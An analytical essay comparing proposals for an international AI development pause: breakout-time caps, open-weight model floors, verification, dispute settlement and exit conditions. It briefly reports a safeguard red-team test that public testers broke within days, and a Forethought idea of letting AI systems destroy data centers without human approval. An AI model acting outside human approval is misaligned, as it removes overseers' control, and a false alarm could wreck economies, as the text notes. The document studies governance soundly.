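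The cap would also tighten when circumstances change. If someone leaks a method that makes training 20 percent more efficient, the supervising authority could order the deletion of the best permitted model and make the next best one the new limit. If someone releases a forbidden model to the public, the authority would reduce the number of chips anyone may hold. But at the historical rate of a threefold gain per year, methods improve by 20 percent every two months, and deletions that frequent would be hard to sustain. Lowering the training limit by a sixth would offset the same leak for new training runs without forcing anyone to delete a product that people use.

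### Whether AI differs from uranium

The proposal justifies its wide margin by contrasting AI, where each advance speeds up the next, with nuclear weapons, where every pound of enriched uranium supposedly takes the same amount of work. The work is constant at a fixed level of enrichment, since a plant takes as long to make its second bomb's worth as its first. But progress toward the first bomb speeds up as enrichment rises. The centrifuges Iran was permitted under its nuclear deal would need almost 13 months to make a bomb's worth from natural uranium, but only nine days from uranium already enriched to 60 percent. The deal's cap of 3.67 percent was useful because it was so far below weapons grade, which makes the deal a better precedent than the proposal claims.

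The last stretch of AI development may also not be the fastest. If r, the measure of returns to AI research, is below 1, it will be the slowest. The more important difference is that engineers can calculate the uranium curve, whereas estimates of r range from 0.4 to 3.6.

The table extends the earlier example, in which the fifth doubling before the danger threshold takes six months, and shows how many doublings below the threshold the cap would have to be:

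| r | For a breakout time of 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 1.2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If progress accelerates strongly, even one year of warning requires a low cap, but extending the warning from there takes only a fairly small further reduction. At r = 2, moving the cap from five doublings below the threshold to seven lengthens breakout time from 17 months to 37. The formula assumes that AI does all the research, so it probably understates breakout time from a cap below full automation.

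### The levers and their costs

Negotiators can combine several measures to reach a target:

| Lever | Effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted capability | A violator starts further from danger | Everyone loses useful models |
| Stored weights | A violator must retrain what it deleted | Nobody can prove that no copy remains |
| Chip stock | Training and research take longer | Less computing for permitted work |
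| Research limits | Breakout time shrinks more slowly | Surveillance of researchers, slower safety work |
| Notice period | An open exit gives more warning, if the leaver honors it | Members respond more slowly to an outsider |
| Scheduled end | Late cheating has little time to pay off | Everyone prepares to race on the last day |

Some restrictions can substitute for others. The proposal suggests that allowing GPT-6 with a given limit on chips might give the same breakout time as allowing only the older Fable 5.0 with twice as many chips. By Gan's square-root rule, halving the chips lengthens the research stage by 41 percent, and doubling it requires cutting the chips by three quarters. Training time, by contrast, doubles when the chips are halved.

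A secret copy of a model's weights becomes more valuable once everyone else has deleted theirs. Deletion also does little to slow the company that built the model, whose engineers could repeat the main training run in weeks if they had enough chips. It works better against thieves and against rivals who train their own models on a stronger model's answers.

A scheduled end helps most when breakout time is long. Under a five-year agreement with a two-year breakout time, a party that starts cheating after the third year can't reach the danger threshold before the agreement expires.

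### The floor set by open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. Hosting sites can remove the files but cannot recall copies that people already have, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes sharing weights as irreversible. A rollback therefore cannot push a violator's starting point below the best open-weight model.

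That floor is close to the frontier. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. Epoch AI had earlier estimated three months. The breakout-time pause assumes six to eight months, which may be more accurate, because the gap seems to be larger on private tests than on public ones. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (October 2026) reports no tendency for the closed models' lead to grow.

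Suppose the frontier is one to two years from danger, as the proposal estimates, and the best open model is four months behind. A violator starting from the open model would then need 16 to 28 months at the current pace. If it needs only 16, deleting every company's closed models would not be enough to meet the two-year target. To stretch 16 months to 24, governments would have to slow research by a third, which by the square-root rule means cutting chips by more than half. These figures apply to a state that leaves the agreement openly and uses everything it has. A secret project with few chips would take much longer.

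Every release raises the floor, which is a strong argument for acting early. Governments can also restrict what people do with open models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those already released. They would instead ban further training of these models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at half their theoretical speed could reach that limit in about five months, so a patient group could exceed it without a monitored data center.

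### Three proposals compared

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | Breakout-time pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 10^24 FLOP per run, plus limits on chips and research | Capability, rising to the level of top human experts by 2035 | Whatever capability and chip limits give the chosen breakout time |
| Distance to danger | Unknown, but probably safe with 2025 methods | Short for official projects, over ten years for a hidden one | Two to three years by estimate, at least one in fact |
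| What shrinks the margin | Secret research, with chips still in place | Growing compute and published methods that nobody may use | Leaked methods and open-weight releases |
| On collapse | The departing state gives up its chip clusters or risks attack | Each side destroys the other's new chips | Force against the worst violators, with no details |
| Intended length | Unlimited, possibly decades | 2029 to 2040 | Not specified |

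The breakout-time pause could supply the numbers for MIRI's draft, which already uses the same reasoning in places. For example, the draft lets the Executive Council limit yearly chip production so that a state can't build up the capacity for a fast breakout after it withdraws.

Plan A has by far the smallest margin in an open collapse. Forethought calculates that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, one that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Under Gan's square-root rule, it would take five weeks in 2033 and just under four days in 2040, which is still far too fast for governments to respond.

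Forethought would therefore start with an approach like Plan A*, which limits compute and lets software improve. It argues that governments could easily add data centers later if that seemed safer, but would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones. The drawbacks are that information may leak to hidden projects and that better software may produce models whose reasoning is harder for people to read.

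### Whether verification can keep states in

A long breakout time is useful only if governments want to keep the agreement. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as leaders, technology and the balance of power change. Plan A gives Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, which may make it unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved the American lead would look like containment to Beijing. Even with verification, each side would still have to trust the other's declarations of its chips, the inspectors, and whoever settles disputes.

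The Iran deal supports Friedman's main point, since the United States left while inspections were working. But verification can remove one reason to leave, the fear that the other side is cheating. AI Futures Project also argues that the country that is falling behind will have more reason to want a deal. That helps explain why that country would sign, but not why the leading country would.

Friedman reports that Plan A's contributors give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and think that if it does, it is about as likely as not to fail within ten years. It could still be better than an immediate race, unless a collapse when much more compute exists is far more dangerous than the race it replaced.

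A country may also be unwilling to punish a violation. Forethought considers what China would do if it caught the United States breaking Plan A. China could have the American data centers destroyed and lose its own in return, or it could keep its data centers and race. Mutual destruction would also weaken China's relative position, because in the scenario it has over half as much compute as the United States by 2040 but only a tenth as much in the protected reserves. Forethought suggests letting AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a single false alarm could wreck both economies.

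Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. Scher and colleagues also describe a staged path to their agreement, so they and Friedman disagree largely about speed. A gradual approach is easier to start, but in the meantime the number of chips grows and the capability floor set by open-weight models rises.

### Disputes between the parties

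Plan A describes at length how each side could destroy the other's chips, but says very little about how they would settle a dispute before that. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators consider it safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents "bargain and threaten", and Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

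One critic objected that governments sign agreements to avoid settling everything by raw power, and would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without rules for handling disagreements. AI Futures Project replied that its members had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but that openness about research and a shared threat of destruction would improve on the present situation. The critic answered that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect incoming missiles, while the warning of an AI breakout would come from a panel of experts who often disagree, which the critic considered a poor basis for destroying data centers.

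MIRI's draft, which has more procedure, requires the accused state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and to admit inspectors within 24 hours if the Executive Council orders an inspection. But the Council must decide unanimously, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. Both would keep using their own intelligence services to look for violations, which would make a veto less harmful but still a problem. Letting the accusing state demand an inspection on its own, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, would be an obvious improvement.

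### Who measures breakout time

Basing a cap on breakout time also gives the parties a reason to dispute the estimate, because it determines which models they may keep. A government has an incentive to report a short breakout time if it wants to hold back its rival, and a long one if it wants to keep its best model. Agreeing on the estimation method before anyone knows the result would help.

Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would test models trained within the limits, check whether anyone had trained them to automate AI research, and watch for new ways of prompting that make old models more capable. This monitoring would show whether the margin was shrinking, but not how many months remained. To estimate that, evaluators would have to measure how fast a team can make progress with the permitted models and a fixed number of chips, as METR's NanoGPT test does on a small scale.

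A full rehearsal of a breakout would create the danger it was meant to measure. A safer exercise would ask a team to start with an older model and reach the level of an existing newer one, without access to the methods its developers used. The team would find it hard to ignore what it already knew, and past progress may be a poor guide to future progress. Still, several trials by evaluators from both countries would provide better evidence than a survey of opinions.

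If the estimates still differ, it is safer to use the shortest credible one for a temporary cut and require agreement before raising the cap again. An unnecessary cut loses some of the benefits of AI for a few months. Deleting weights should require stronger evidence, because a party that has truly deleted a model can't restore it if the estimate proves wrong.

### How an agreement ends

Parties also need to know when they may raise the cap. Finke compares possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much freedom they leave states, and whether they have worked before. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is a much better guide but much harder to judge. Finke describes a test in which paid attackers spent 3,000 hours without fully breaking a model's safeguards.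 When the developer opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If the condition for raising the cap had been that the model pass the first test, it would have been met too early.

Other conditions for raising the cap are open to manipulation. If the cap could rise after some years without serious AI incidents, anyone who wanted to stop it from rising could cause an incident. If it could rise only after all the powers had joined a single global project, any country whose membership was essential could block the increase by staying out.

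Finke therefore recommends a fixed term of five years, during which a new international body would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. He borrows the idea from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before committing to specific cuts. Unlike that convention, an AI agreement would impose restrictions from the start and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them. Those conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

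A halt with an end date may attract governments that would never sign an unlimited one, but a party that wants to race can easily escape it by rejecting every proposed condition, refusing the extension and preparing for the day it expires. MIRI's draft instead stays in force until the Council agrees to change it, with a review conference every three years. Its suggested conditions for release include a record of solving safety problems over several years.

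Parties that set the cap by breakout time could relax it gradually. If better vaccines and cheap air filters made engineered pandemics less deadly, AI would have to be more capable to cause the same harm. The danger threshold would rise, and the parties could raise the cap while keeping it two or three years of breakout time below the threshold. They could not do this for superintelligence until they had good evidence that people could control it.
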